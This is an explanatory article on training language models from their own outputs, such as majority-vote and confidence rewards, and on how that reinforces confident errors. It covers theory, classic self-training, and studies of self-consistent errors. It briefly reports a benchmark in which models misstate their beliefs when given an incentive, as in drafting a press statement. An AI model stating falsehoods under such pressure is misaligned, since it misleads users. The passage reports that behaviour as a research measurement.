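# Training language models toward truth on their own beliefs: circularity and the reinforcement of confident errors

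## What it means to train a model on its own beliefs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write an answer, it draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights to make some outputs more probable and others less. To do this, a developer needs a signal of which outputs are better, and it usually comes from outside the model, from human writing, human judges or an answer key. With a self-derived truth signal, the developer instead computes the signal only from the model's own outputs, probabilities or internal states, and treats it as a stand-in for correctness.

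The main attraction of training a model on its own beliefs is its lower cost. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that answer keys are expensive, and that reliable ones become hard to get once a model matches the experts who would write them.

### How developers train language models

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The network learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text, and in doing so picks up most of its factual knowledge, along with misconceptions that the text repeats often enough. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

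In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each answer a number, called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Methods differ in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer against a key or run the code. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also starts from pairs of answers with one marked as better, but it adjusts the weights directly, without a separate reward model, so that the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

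A developer can train a model on signals derived from the model itself in several ways. They can fine-tune it on the answers it gives most often, rank its answers by its confidence to build DPO pairs, or reward agreement with its majority answer. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, describe a progression in training signals from human preferences to answer keys to internal feedback, with less outside supervision at each step.

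### Misreporting and being mistaken

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". The model may favour Canberra when asked neutrally but answer Sydney because the user insisted on it or because random sampling happened to select it. Or it may favour Sydney no matter how anyone asks. *Representation Engineering* (2023) makes this distinction, dividing failures of truthfulness into dishonesty and what it calls capability failures.

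*Truthful AI* (2021) gives exact definitions. A system is honest if it states only what it believes, undeluded if it believes only what is true, and truthful if it states only what is true. In symbols, for every statement S:

- honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)
- truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)

A model is truthful if it is both honest, meaning that it says what it believes, and free from delusion, meaning that what it believes is true. A training signal derived from the model itself can plainly help, to some extent, to make its statements match its beliefs. Researchers dispute whether such a signal can also help to make its beliefs match the facts.

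| Belief | Statement | What has gone wrong | Could a self-derived signal repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (right) | "Canberra" (matches) | Nothing | Nothing to repair |
| Canberra (right) | "Sydney" (does not match) | The model misreports a true belief | Yes: it favours Canberra |
| Sydney (wrong) | "Sydney" (matches) | The model honestly reports a false belief | No: it rewards the error |
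| Sydney (wrong) | "Canberra" (does not match) | The model misreports a false belief and happens to be right | No: it pulls the answer back to Sydney |

The bottom row covers cases where a model gives a correct answer that it does not favour, for example because the user's question hinted at it. Changing that answer to match the model's belief makes the model more honest but less truthful. *Truthful AI* similarly warns that a system that gains from saying something false can satisfy an honesty rule by coming to believe the falsehood, and that training which rewards both honesty and the false statement could unintentionally cause this.

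The "yes" in the table also depends on the developer inferring the belief from something other than the faulty statement. If a user's insistence pushes eight out of ten samples to Sydney, a majority vote among those ten will also give Sydney.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test whether a model misreports its beliefs separately from whether those beliefs are mistaken. They ask a model about a fact three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions when the fact is a yes-or-no matter, and take the consistent answer as its belief. Then they put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to state something false, such as drafting a press statement, and compare its statement with that belief. Across 27 models, all from early 2025 or before, accuracy of belief rose with the computing power spent on training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under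 pressure fell (−0.60). An automated judge did the scoring and agreed with hand labels 86.4% of the time, so the figures are approximate, but the opposite signs are hard to explain if misreporting and being mistaken are one problem.

A model may also have no belief on a question, which the four cases do not cover. Ren and colleagues record "no belief" when the neutral answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a commonly used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it has more likely made something up than learned a falsehood. A training signal can still favor one answer when the model has no belief. If a model is asked ten times for the birthplace of an obscure poet and gives nine different towns, a majority vote rewards the one town that came up twice. Training on that vote could turn a guess into a confident belief.

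### Where a developer can read off a belief

Researchers cannot read a model's beliefs directly, so they have to ascribe them. *Truthful AI* suggests that a good method of ascribing beliefs should predict what the system does where it acts competently and correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. Researchers have tried several methods.

The most common is agreement among samples. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used it only for answering, with no training involved: draw up to 40 worked solutions to a problem and take the most frequent final answer. On arithmetic this beat the usual single answer for all four language models in the comparison. The intuition, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) puts it, is that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer while mistakes scatter. To turn the vote into a training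 signal, give sample *i* with final answer *a<sub>i</sub>* the reward

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common answer among } a_1,\dots,a_N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Belief here means the answer that collects the most probability once one adds up all the lines of reasoning that end in it.

Another family of signals uses the token probabilities directly. One version rewards a text for the average log-probability of its tokens. Another rewards low entropy. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each step, from zero when one token has all of it to a maximum when all tokens are equally likely. Xing and colleagues use the probability gap between the top two tokens. According to He and colleagues, all such rewards are different formulas for the same thing, confidence in the text as written. A belief is then a particular wording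 to which the model assigns high probability. This definition suits facts poorly, because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", split its probability.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic, proposes asking a model to judge its own answers. After the model answers a question, a new prompt shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The probability the model assigns to "true" is called P(True). Under this method, a model's beliefs are what it judges to be true when asked, which may differ from what it tends to write. These judgments tend to be lenient because models often find their own samples plausible, but Kadavath and colleagues got better judgments by first showing the model several of its other samples.

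A probe is a small classifier that sorts statements into true and false using the model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing a statement) instead of its output. Fitting a probe to statements that people have already labeled brings in outside information, so only probes fitted without such labels count as self-derived. Developers fit these using structure that truth ought to have, for instance that a statement and its negation fall on opposite sides of the classifier's boundary. The side on which a statement falls counts as the model's belief about it, but the boundary may separate statements by some other feature of the text instead of by truth.

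Mutual consistency applies to many questions at once. The developer searches for a set of true/false labels in which the model can predict each label from the rest and no two labels contradict each other. A label then counts as a belief only if it belongs to the best-fitting set. Consistency is a weaker constraint than it looks, because flipping every label in a list of claims of the form "A is larger than B" creates no new contradictions.

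These measures can disagree. Suppose a model's most probable solution to a sum has probability 0.2 and gives the answer 42, while eight other solutions, each with probability 0.1, all give 48. A majority vote over many sampled solutions would then favor 48, which has 80% of the probability. The model might still answer "false" when asked whether 48 is correct. Two label-free methods could therefore push the same model in opposite directions on the same question, so claims about what self-training does to "the model's beliefs" should be tied to a specific measure.

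### Self-training before language models, and the worry about circularity

Machine-learning researchers encountered most of this decades ago in classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images into categories. *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) traces self-training to work by Scudder in 1965. In self-training, a classifier trains on the labelled examples, labels the rest, and trains again on its own output. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, did this with a neural network, treating its top guess for each unlabelled image as the true label. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 21.89% to 16.15%. Lee observed that the method amounts to entropy minimisation, which penalises a classifier for spreading probability across categories. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, described a risk they called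 confirmation bias: a network that generates its own targets will get some wrong, and if those targets are weighted too heavily, it stops learning anything new. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the effect on a standard set of small photographs. With 4,000 labels, plain pseudo-labelling left an error of 11.40%. Blending pairs of images and their labels, which keeps the network from becoming overconfident, cut it to 7.16%. With only 500 labels, blending still left an error of 32.10%, so they guaranteed a minimum number of genuinely labelled images in every training batch.

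In its simplest form, training a classifier on its own guesses does not improve it. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) note in *Self-Training* that pseudo-labelling all the data at once yields a classifier that performs identically to the original, which is why practical methods add only the most confident guesses at each round. Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, on which Lee drew, make the more general point that unlabelled data carry no information about the labels unless one assumes some relationship between the two. The usual assumption is that categories form separate clusters. Grandvalet and Bengio tested what happens when this is false by drawing data in two clusters and running the true boundary through the middle of each. A standard clustering model got steadily worse as they gave it more unlabelled data. Their own method did not, but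 only because they tuned it on labelled examples, and the tuning set the weight on unlabelled data close to zero.

A language model trained only on signals it generates itself has no labelled examples to correct its errors. Training instead relies on the assumption that confident or repeated answers tend to be correct. Suppose the model is asked for the capital of Australia and seven of its ten sampled answers are Canberra. A majority-vote reward makes Canberra more likely, and the model improves, but the same reward would reinforce Sydney if that were the majority answer, because it measures only agreement. Xing and colleagues acknowledge this risk for majority voting, and He and colleagues argue, with a convergence theorem, that all rewards based on the model's own confidence or agreement end up sharpening its initial preferences.

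The circularity worry leads to a testable claim that self-derived signals can bring a model's answers into line with its beliefs but cannot improve the beliefs. Higher accuracy after training does not refute this claim. A model whose majority answer is right 70% of the time but whose single answers are right 55% of the time can reach 70% by always giving the majority answer, with no change in its beliefs. It would count against the claim if training, without outside information, changed the model's favoured answer from wrong to right on more questions than it changed from right to wrong. This is conceivable, because a model may hold the pieces of a correct answer without having put them together, and practice on questions it gets right may carry over to questions it gets wrong.

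## What the theory predicts when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself

Majority voting is the easiest self-derived signal to analyse because its reward takes only two values. He et al. work out how one round of training changes the share of samples ending in each answer, and what happens over repeated rounds.

### One round of voting

Reinforcement learning on language models usually balances collecting reward against staying close to a reference model. In symbols, for a question *x* and responses *y*, the developer looks for the distribution over responses π that solves

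$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the new distribution moves away from the reference, and β (the regularisation strength) sets how heavily the objective penalises that move. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another no longer improves the objective. The optimal distribution therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by e<sup>r/β</sup>, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

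Under a majority-vote reward, responses that end in the most common answer have r = 1 and all others have r = 0. The update therefore multiplies the former by e<sup>1/β</sup> and the latter by 1. If *p* is the total share of responses ending in the leading answer, its share after a full update is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Equivalently, each full update multiplies the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by e<sup>1/β</sup>. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the leading answer is correct.

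In one example, β = 1 and the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to one wrong answer, 0.35 to the right answer, and a total of 0.25 to other wrong answers.

| Full updates | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The right answer starts five points behind and ends near zero. If the two starting values were swapped, the same arithmetic would bring it to 0.93.

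Real training is slower because a developer normally takes only one gradient step per round of votes, which moves the leading answer's share part of the way from its old value to the optimum given by the formula. If each step covered a tenth of that distance, the first would raise the wrong answer's share from 0.40 to about 0.42 instead of 0.64.

The table also assumes that the reference model changes during training, because He and colleagues measure distance from the current model. If the developer instead penalised distance from the original model throughout, the optimum would stay at the first full update, which is 0.64 in this example. This safeguard weakens quickly as β shrinks. With β = 0.1, a single full update already takes 0.40 to more than 0.999.

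### Repeating the round

Theorem 1 of He and colleagues describes the long run. The developer repeatedly samples responses, finds the majority answer, rewards agreement with it and updates the model. Given two assumptions, the leading answer's share converges to 1 and every other answer's share to 0:

- Majority stability: the answer that wins the first vote wins all later ones.
- Effective learning: each update raises the winner's share.

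In the limit, the responses that reach the winning answer keep their original proportions, so voting on final answers does not favour better reasoning among them. If a sound derivation and a lucky guess both end in 42, and the model initially wrote the sound derivation twice as often, it still does so at the end.

The effective-learning assumption must require more than an increase at every step, because a share that goes 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on always rises but never passes 0.50. The proof uses a stricter version, in which each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. That fraction also governs the speed of learning. The theorem states that the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of e<sup>−1/β</sup> per round, but this rate applies near the end of training and only if every update is full. With β = 1, a full update leaves about 37% of the gap, whereas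 a step covering a tenth of the distance leaves about 94%. If learning stalls, the model may end up with only a moderate preference for its leading answer.

Majority stability can fail through luck in sampling. He et al. argue that with enough samples the vote reliably picks the model's most probable answer, which training then makes more probable. When they trained on single problems with 1,024 samples per vote, the majority (in this literature, often only the largest group) never changed. On one problem the leading answer's share rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth, 91.1% at the twentieth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. But their ordinary training runs use eight samples, which is few when the top answers have similar shares. With the shares in the table, and the other wrong answers scattered, the right answer beats the leading wrong one in about 36% of eight-sample votes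 and ties with it in another 16%. A few early wins could give the right answer a permanent lead. Luck can also cost a right answer a narrow initial lead, and on average it favours whichever answer is already more probable.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers one question at a time. A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so an update that strengthens a wrong answer to one also shifts the answers to others, for better or worse. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that training on some questions changes the leading answer to others, and only training runs can show how often this happens.

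The theorem also applies only to majority voting. He and colleagues give a proof sketch for most rewards based on the model's confidence. They argue that these rewards always score a more probable response above a less probable one, so each update widens the gap in probability between them. One popular confidence measure, which rewards the model for moving its token probabilities away from an even spread, lacks this property, and they leave it to a separate analysis.

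Even when all these rewards sharpen the model's distribution, they can favor different answers, so the choice of reward can determine which answer the model learns to give. If the reward is the log-probability of the whole response, the optimal update raises each response's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. With β = 1, that means squaring. In the earlier example, the model's single most probable solution, at 0.2, gives 42, while eight solutions at 0.1 each give 48. Majority voting drives the model toward 48, which starts with 80% of the probability. Repeated squaring instead raises the share of 42 from 20% to 33%, then 67%, then 97%.

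### How often the majority is right

The case for voting rests on an old calculation, usually credited to Condorcet, which shows that a majority vote amplifies whichever tendency the individual samples already have. If each independent sample is right with probability 0.6, a majority of 15 samples is right about 79% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each sample is right with probability 0.4 and the wrong samples all agree with each other, a majority of 15 is right about 21% of the time, and that falls further as the number of samples grows.

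To win, the right answer needs a larger share of the samples than the most popular wrong answer. When wrong samples do not agree with each other, the share it needs is much less than half. At 0.4, it will usually win against six wrong answers with 0.1 each. In the table above, 0.35 was not enough because a wrong answer had a larger share.

Samples from one model on one question are independent draws, so the usual worry about voters influencing each other does not apply. But the probability of being right differs from question to question, and this affects how much voting helps. Compare two models that each get 60% of single samples right. The first has a 0.6 chance on every question, and a vote of 15 raises its accuracy to 79%. The second has a 0.8 chance on half the questions and a 0.4 chance on the other half, and its wrong samples agree with each other. Voting raises its accuracy to 99.6%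 on the easier half and lowers it to 21% on the harder half, for an average of just over 60%. The second model becomes far more consistent but gains almost no accuracy. To predict whether voting will help, a developer therefore needs to know how a model's errors are distributed across questions, as well as its average accuracy.

### The ceiling on accuracy

The best case for a self-derived signal is a model that is perfectly calibrated, so that answers to which it gives probability 0.6 are right 60% of the time. Suppose that on some kind of question its three candidate answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the model answers by sampling, it is right with probability

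$$0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$$

If the model always gives its top answer, it is right 60% of the time. Sharpening raises its accuracy by 14 percentage points without teaching it anything new about the world.

It also cannot go any higher this way. Let *q<sub>i</sub>* be the model's calibrated probability for answer *i*, and suppose that after training it gives answer *i* with frequency *w<sub>i</sub>*. If those frequencies depend only on the model's existing probabilities, its expected accuracy on the question is

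$$\sum_i w_i\, q_i \;\le\; \max_i q_i$$

because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. Over many questions, the ceiling is the average of the top probabilities. A calibrated model whose top probability is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half can reach 70%.

This training improves the model's answers but makes its calibration much worse. Once the model gives its top answer every time, its confidence as measured by repeated samples is 100%, while its accuracy is 60%. The logarithmic score, a standard way to grade probabilities, penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. The average penalty is 0.90 (in natural logarithms) for the original 0.6/0.3/0.1 belief, and it rises to 1.85 after training pushes that belief to 0.98/0.01/0.01.

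Real models are not perfectly calibrated. For them, the highest accuracy that sharpening can reach is how often the top answer is right. If answers with a stated probability of 0.6 are right only 35% of the time, sharpening makes the model fully confident on those questions but only 35% accurate.

All of this assumes that the model's beliefs stay fixed and that training changes only how it answers from them. That leaves open whether self-training could improve the beliefs. The usual argument that it can't comes from information theory.

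### Information and computation

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, begin from the objection that self-training cannot create information that the model lacks. The mathematical basis is the data-processing inequality. Let *T* be the facts, *M* the original model and *M′* the model after self-training. If *M′* depends on the facts only through *M*, plus some random numbers, then

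$$I(T; M') \le I(T; M)$$

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. (The training questions count as part of the input, since a question such as "In what year did the bridge collapse?" gives away that it did.)

This inequality is true, but it rules out less than people tend to assume. Mutual information includes everything that someone with unlimited computing power could work out from the weights, whether or not the model uses it. A model may know the rules of multiplication and still favour a wrong product for two four-digit numbers. The right product follows from the rules, so training the model to favour it would add no mutual information. The same is true of a model that has learned who someone's mother is and who that woman's mother was, but names the wrong grandmother when asked. By contrast, if nothing in the training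 text bears on where an obscure poet was born, no amount of computation on the weights will recover the birthplace.

The inequality rules out learning new, independent facts from self-training alone, but it allows a favoured answer to change from wrong to right when the right answer follows from the model's other beliefs. This difference matters for truthfulness because many confident errors about the world are ones that no calculation would expose. The inequality also doesn't guarantee that self-training will find the right answers that do follow from the model's beliefs, and it is equally compatible with the model getting worse.

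Huang and colleagues suggest that the observed gains come from "hidden knowledge", which a model can recognise more easily than it can produce. The model's own probabilities give a simple example. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Three continuations are equally likely after A, so each complete response beginning with A has probability 0.2. Only one continuation is possible after B, so that response has probability 0.4. A model that picks the most likely token at each step starts with A and produces a response half as probable as the one beginning with B. For long responses, finding the most probable one is computationally intractable in the worst case, although computing the probability of any given response is easy.

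Self-training can teach a model to produce its most probable response without searching for it each time. The developer draws many responses to each prompt, keeps the one to which the model gives the highest probability, and fine-tunes on those. Huang and colleagues prove that this works if the model's most probable response is likely enough to appear among the samples. Their measure, the coverage coefficient, is the average over prompts of 1 divided by that response's probability. When the probability is 1 in 1,000, a developer needs on the order of 1,000 samples to see the response once. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed by any method relying on such sampling must grow with the coverage coefficient in this way. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes do better. Once the most probable response has more than half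 of the total probability, a model that picks the most probable token at each step is certain to produce it.

These theorems concern reaching the response to which the model assigns the highest probability, whether or not it is correct. Huang and colleagues treat the link between probability and correctness as an empirical matter and offer some evidence for it. On competition mathematics problems, for example, the small model Phi-3.5-Mini gave noticeably higher probability to its correct solutions than to its incorrect ones. In terms of the claim under test, their result concerns bringing answers into line with beliefs. If a model's belief is its most probable complete response, this kind of self-training leaves the belief unchanged and trains the model to express it.

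### When wrong labels have right neighbours

There are theorems in which a classifier trained on its own labels ends up more accurate than the one that produced them. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove one under what they call an expansion assumption. Call two inputs neighbours if a small change turns one into the other, such as cropping a photograph slightly. Expansion means that, within each true category, any small enough set of inputs *V* has a noticeably larger set of neighbours *N*(*V*):

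$$P(N(V)) \;\ge\; \min\{\,c\,P(V),\, 1\,\}, \qquad c > 1$$

The theorem also requires that few inputs have neighbours whose true category differs from their own, and that most of the initial labels are right. Suppose the first classifier labels a few photographs of dogs "cat". By expansion, those photographs have many neighbours outside the mislabelled set, and the classifier has labelled most of those "dog". The developer then trains a new classifier to fit the labels while also giving neighbours the same label. It cannot do both perfectly, and it does best by overruling the few wrong labels. Amini and colleagues describe a related result in which simple linear classifiers need fewer labelled examples to reach the truth when they train on their own labels, again provided that they start from a good enough point.

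This example shows that self-training can correct a confident error. It works because the developer has added the assumption that cropping a photograph does not turn a dog into a cat. That assumption requires no answer key, but it is a claim about the world and can be false. Grandvalet and Bengio's experiment with a boundary through the middle of each cluster showed what happens when an assumption of this kind fails.

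The theorem concerns classifiers, and it is unclear how far it applies to language models. Rewording a question is a natural analogue of cropping an image. Training a model to give the same answer to every phrasing should fix errors that appear in only a few phrasings and reinforce those that appear in most. A misconception that appears in every phrasing is even worse, because the errors have no correctly labelled neighbours that training could use to correct them.

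Reasoning looks like a more favourable case than isolated facts, though this is a guess from the form of the theorem. Problems that can be solved by the same method are neighbours, because a model that applies long division correctly to most of them has a procedure that also works for the rest. A poet's birthplace has few such neighbours, since knowing where a thousand other poets were born helps little in working out where this one was born.

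### Coherence across many questions

A developer can also ask which set of answers fits together best across many questions, instead of looking at each question alone. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>n</sub>* as

$$\chi = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_k \mid a_1, \dots, a_{k-1})$$

Each term is the log-probability the model gives to one answer after seeing the earlier ones. The total is never positive, and the closer it is to zero, the fewer bits it takes to send the answers to someone who already has the model. Qiu and colleagues search for coherent sets of answers by repeatedly picking a question and having the model answer it again given its current answers to the others. They show that debate between two copies of a model is an instance of this procedure, and that several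 other label-free methods approximate it or use a close variant.

Rewarding coherence can overturn the answers a model favours when it considers each question separately. In one illustration, a model guessing which sauces someone uses gives probability 0.3 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to each of four pairs without mayonnaise: mustard or some other sauce on burgers, combined with ketchup or some other sauce on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, even though mayonnaise is the least likely choice for each food separately, at 0.30 against 0.35 for each alternative.

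If those probabilities were calibrated, choosing the coherent pair would lower accuracy, because each mayonnaise answer would be right 30% of the time, compared with 35% for mustard or ketchup. The model would have a better chance of being right on both questions at once (30% instead of 17.5%). The same ceiling applies here. When a model's probabilities are calibrated and already fit together, searching for coherence cannot raise accuracy above what the model gets by choosing the top answer to each question.

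The definition of coherence assumes that the order of the questions makes no difference, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true of language models. A model that reads its own answers to related questions before answering does further computation, and may reach a conclusion it would have missed. In their test with a model of one billion parameters, accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds of re-answering. Most runs were more accurate partway through than at the end. Each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but picking the best round after the fact makes the method look better than it is. On problems that played no part in the search, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%. The model's developer, Meta, reports 44.4% on the same benchmark under different conditions, so much of the gain may come from recovering ability that the initial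 prompts failed to bring out.

The main theorem of Qiu and colleagues concerns a developer who has *N* labelled examples and wants answers that are coherent and fit those labels. The guaranteed accuracy is highest when the probabilities used to measure coherence are as close as possible to the distribution that generated the true answers. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the natural starting model, since it has learned from the largest available sample. In their account, the information about what is true comes from pretraining and the labels, and coherence helps to spread it across the answers.

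The guarantee is fairly loose. A simpler bound in the same work limits the gap between accuracy on the labelled examples and accuracy overall:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a set of answers that takes 50 bits to describe, 1,000 labelled examples and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 23 percentage points. With 100 examples it is at most 73. With none, the bound has no content at all. Qiu and colleagues are candid that their main theorem maximises a worst-case lower bound, which need not make coherence the best method in practice. For the case that matters most here, in which a developer optimises coherence without any labels, they offer a conjecture and a heuristic argument.

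One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be perfectly coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that a pretrained model would find most such theories improbable, because they contradict so much of the text it learned from. This reply is fair for fringe theories but much weaker for mistakes that the training text repeats, because the answers then have to cohere with those mistakes too. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining is enough to single out the true set of answers. They also warn that the damage to accuracy can be arbitrarily large when a developer optimises coherence over many questions in an area that the labelled data barely covers.

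### The gauge that checks itself

Philosophers have argued about a version of this problem since 2000, when Jonathan Vogel published a case about a driver named Roxanne. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* uses the case to examine reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne learns how much petrol she has by reading her gauge. The gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it reliable or unreliable. One day it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She also believes, correctly, that the gauge reads "full", and from these two beliefs she infers that the gauge was right on this occasion. After ten days of this, she has recorded ten correct readings out of ten and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

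The reasoning is clearly flawed, but it is hard for a reliabilist to say which step is at fault. Reading a reliable gauge and looking at a dial are both reliable processes, and inferring general reliability from ten successes is ordinary induction. Some philosophers have tried to accept the conclusion as knowledge. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, argues that these attempts fail and that the reasoning involves a general form of circularity.

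If Roxanne's gauge were stuck on "full", she would go through the same steps and finish with the same perfect record. Her procedure could not have detected an error, so finding none is no evidence that the gauge is accurate. A majority-vote reward has the same defect when a developer reads it as a measure of accuracy. As training proceeds, the model agrees with its own majority more often, and the reward climbs toward 1 whether the majority answers are right or wrong. The model's situation is worse than Roxanne's in one respect, because rewarding an answer makes the model more likely to give it again, while reading a gauge doesn't change the gauge.

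Roxanne could detect a stuck fuel gauge without opening the tank by comparing its reading with the number of miles she had driven. Checking a model's answers against its answers to related questions can similarly expose errors, but only errors that the answers do not share. The answers all come from the same weights, trained on the same text, so where that text is consistently mistaken, they will agree with each other and be wrong.

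## How often models agree with themselves on a wrong answer

Voting can only reward the truth on questions where a model's most common answer is right. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the extreme case, in which every sample gives the same wrong answer. For each question they took the greedy answer, which the model writes by choosing the most probable token at every step. When that answer was wrong, they drew 15 random samples, counting two answers as equivalent in meaning if each implied the other. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were equivalent and as inconsistent otherwise.

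Counting an error as self-consistent only when all 15 samples agree leaves out many wrong answers that would still win a majority vote. A wrong answer with an 80% chance of appearing in each sample will almost always win the vote, but it has only about a 4% chance of appearing in all 15. Even with a 95% chance in each sample, it appears in all 15 less than half the time. On the other hand, Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which exaggerates agreement by making the samples less random. At a temperature of 1, the model draws tokens with the probabilities it computed, and at 0.5 the sampler squares those probabilities and rescales them. If a one-token answer has 81% of the probability and a single rival has the rest, the first answer's probability rises to 95%. The number of self-consistent errors therefore depends partly on the unanimity requirement and the temperature.

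Tan and colleagues tested nine models from 2024: five sizes of Qwen2.5, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and four sizes of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, with 1 to 70 billion. They used science exam questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

If this pattern holds, voting helps larger models less, at least on questions like these. Suppose a small model makes 400 errors on 1,000 questions, and 100 of them are self-consistent. If a larger model makes 200 errors and 100 are still self-consistent, the share of errors that voting can't fix rises from a quarter to a half. Even if the number of self-consistent errors stays the same, the errors themselves may differ. The larger model may have learned the right answer to some questions while consistently giving a wrong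 answer to others, where the smaller model's answers varied.

### Why agreement cannot expose these errors

Self-consistent errors would do less harm if a developer could detect them and leave them out of training. One of the best-known detectors is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. It draws several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups:

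$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*. If six of ten answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, and each answer counts equally, the semantic entropy is 0.90, using natural logarithms. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. Grouping by meaning keeps different wordings of the same answer from counting as disagreement.

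The detector flags answers with high entropy as likely errors. Its AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right answer, with ties counting as half. When every sample agrees on a wrong answer, the entropy is zero, and no right answer can score lower than that. The error can tie with a right answer but never beat it, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{a right answer has zero entropy}) \;\le\; 0.5$$

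Semantic entropy therefore cannot do better than chance on these errors, however good the model is. Tan and colleagues measured scores between 0.36 and 0.54 across four models and both sets of questions. Two of the eight scores were slightly above chance (0.5), probably because the detector used ten samples instead of the fifteen that defined the errors.

They also tested detectors that do not rely on agreement. To make the comparison fair, they paired equal numbers of self-consistent and inconsistent errors with equal numbers of right answers. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

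| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe, with labels from TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe, with labels from SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The failure of semantic entropy follows from the definition of the errors, so the other rows are more informative. P(True), the model's judgment of its own answer, did better than chance in all eight tests, with scores from 0.53 to 0.75. It needs no labels, so a model can hold some usable doubt about an answer that it gives every time. The probes did better, but with the help of outside labels. Their scores show that the model's activations carry some information about these errors that repeated sampling misses. (A probe that also reads a second model's activations does better still.)

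Even a perfect detector would solve only part of the problem. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in all 15 samples, a detector can cast doubt on that answer, but the developer has no sample with "Canberra" to reward. Training on the majority vote would do little further damage here, because every sample gets the same reward and the wrong answer already has nearly all the probability. Voting makes errors worse when the model's most common answer is wrong but it still sometimes gives others.

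### Wrong majorities in newer models

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured these errors, where a model's samples do not all agree. Ding and 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family (April 2025), 50 per question at temperature 1. One of the two tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions.

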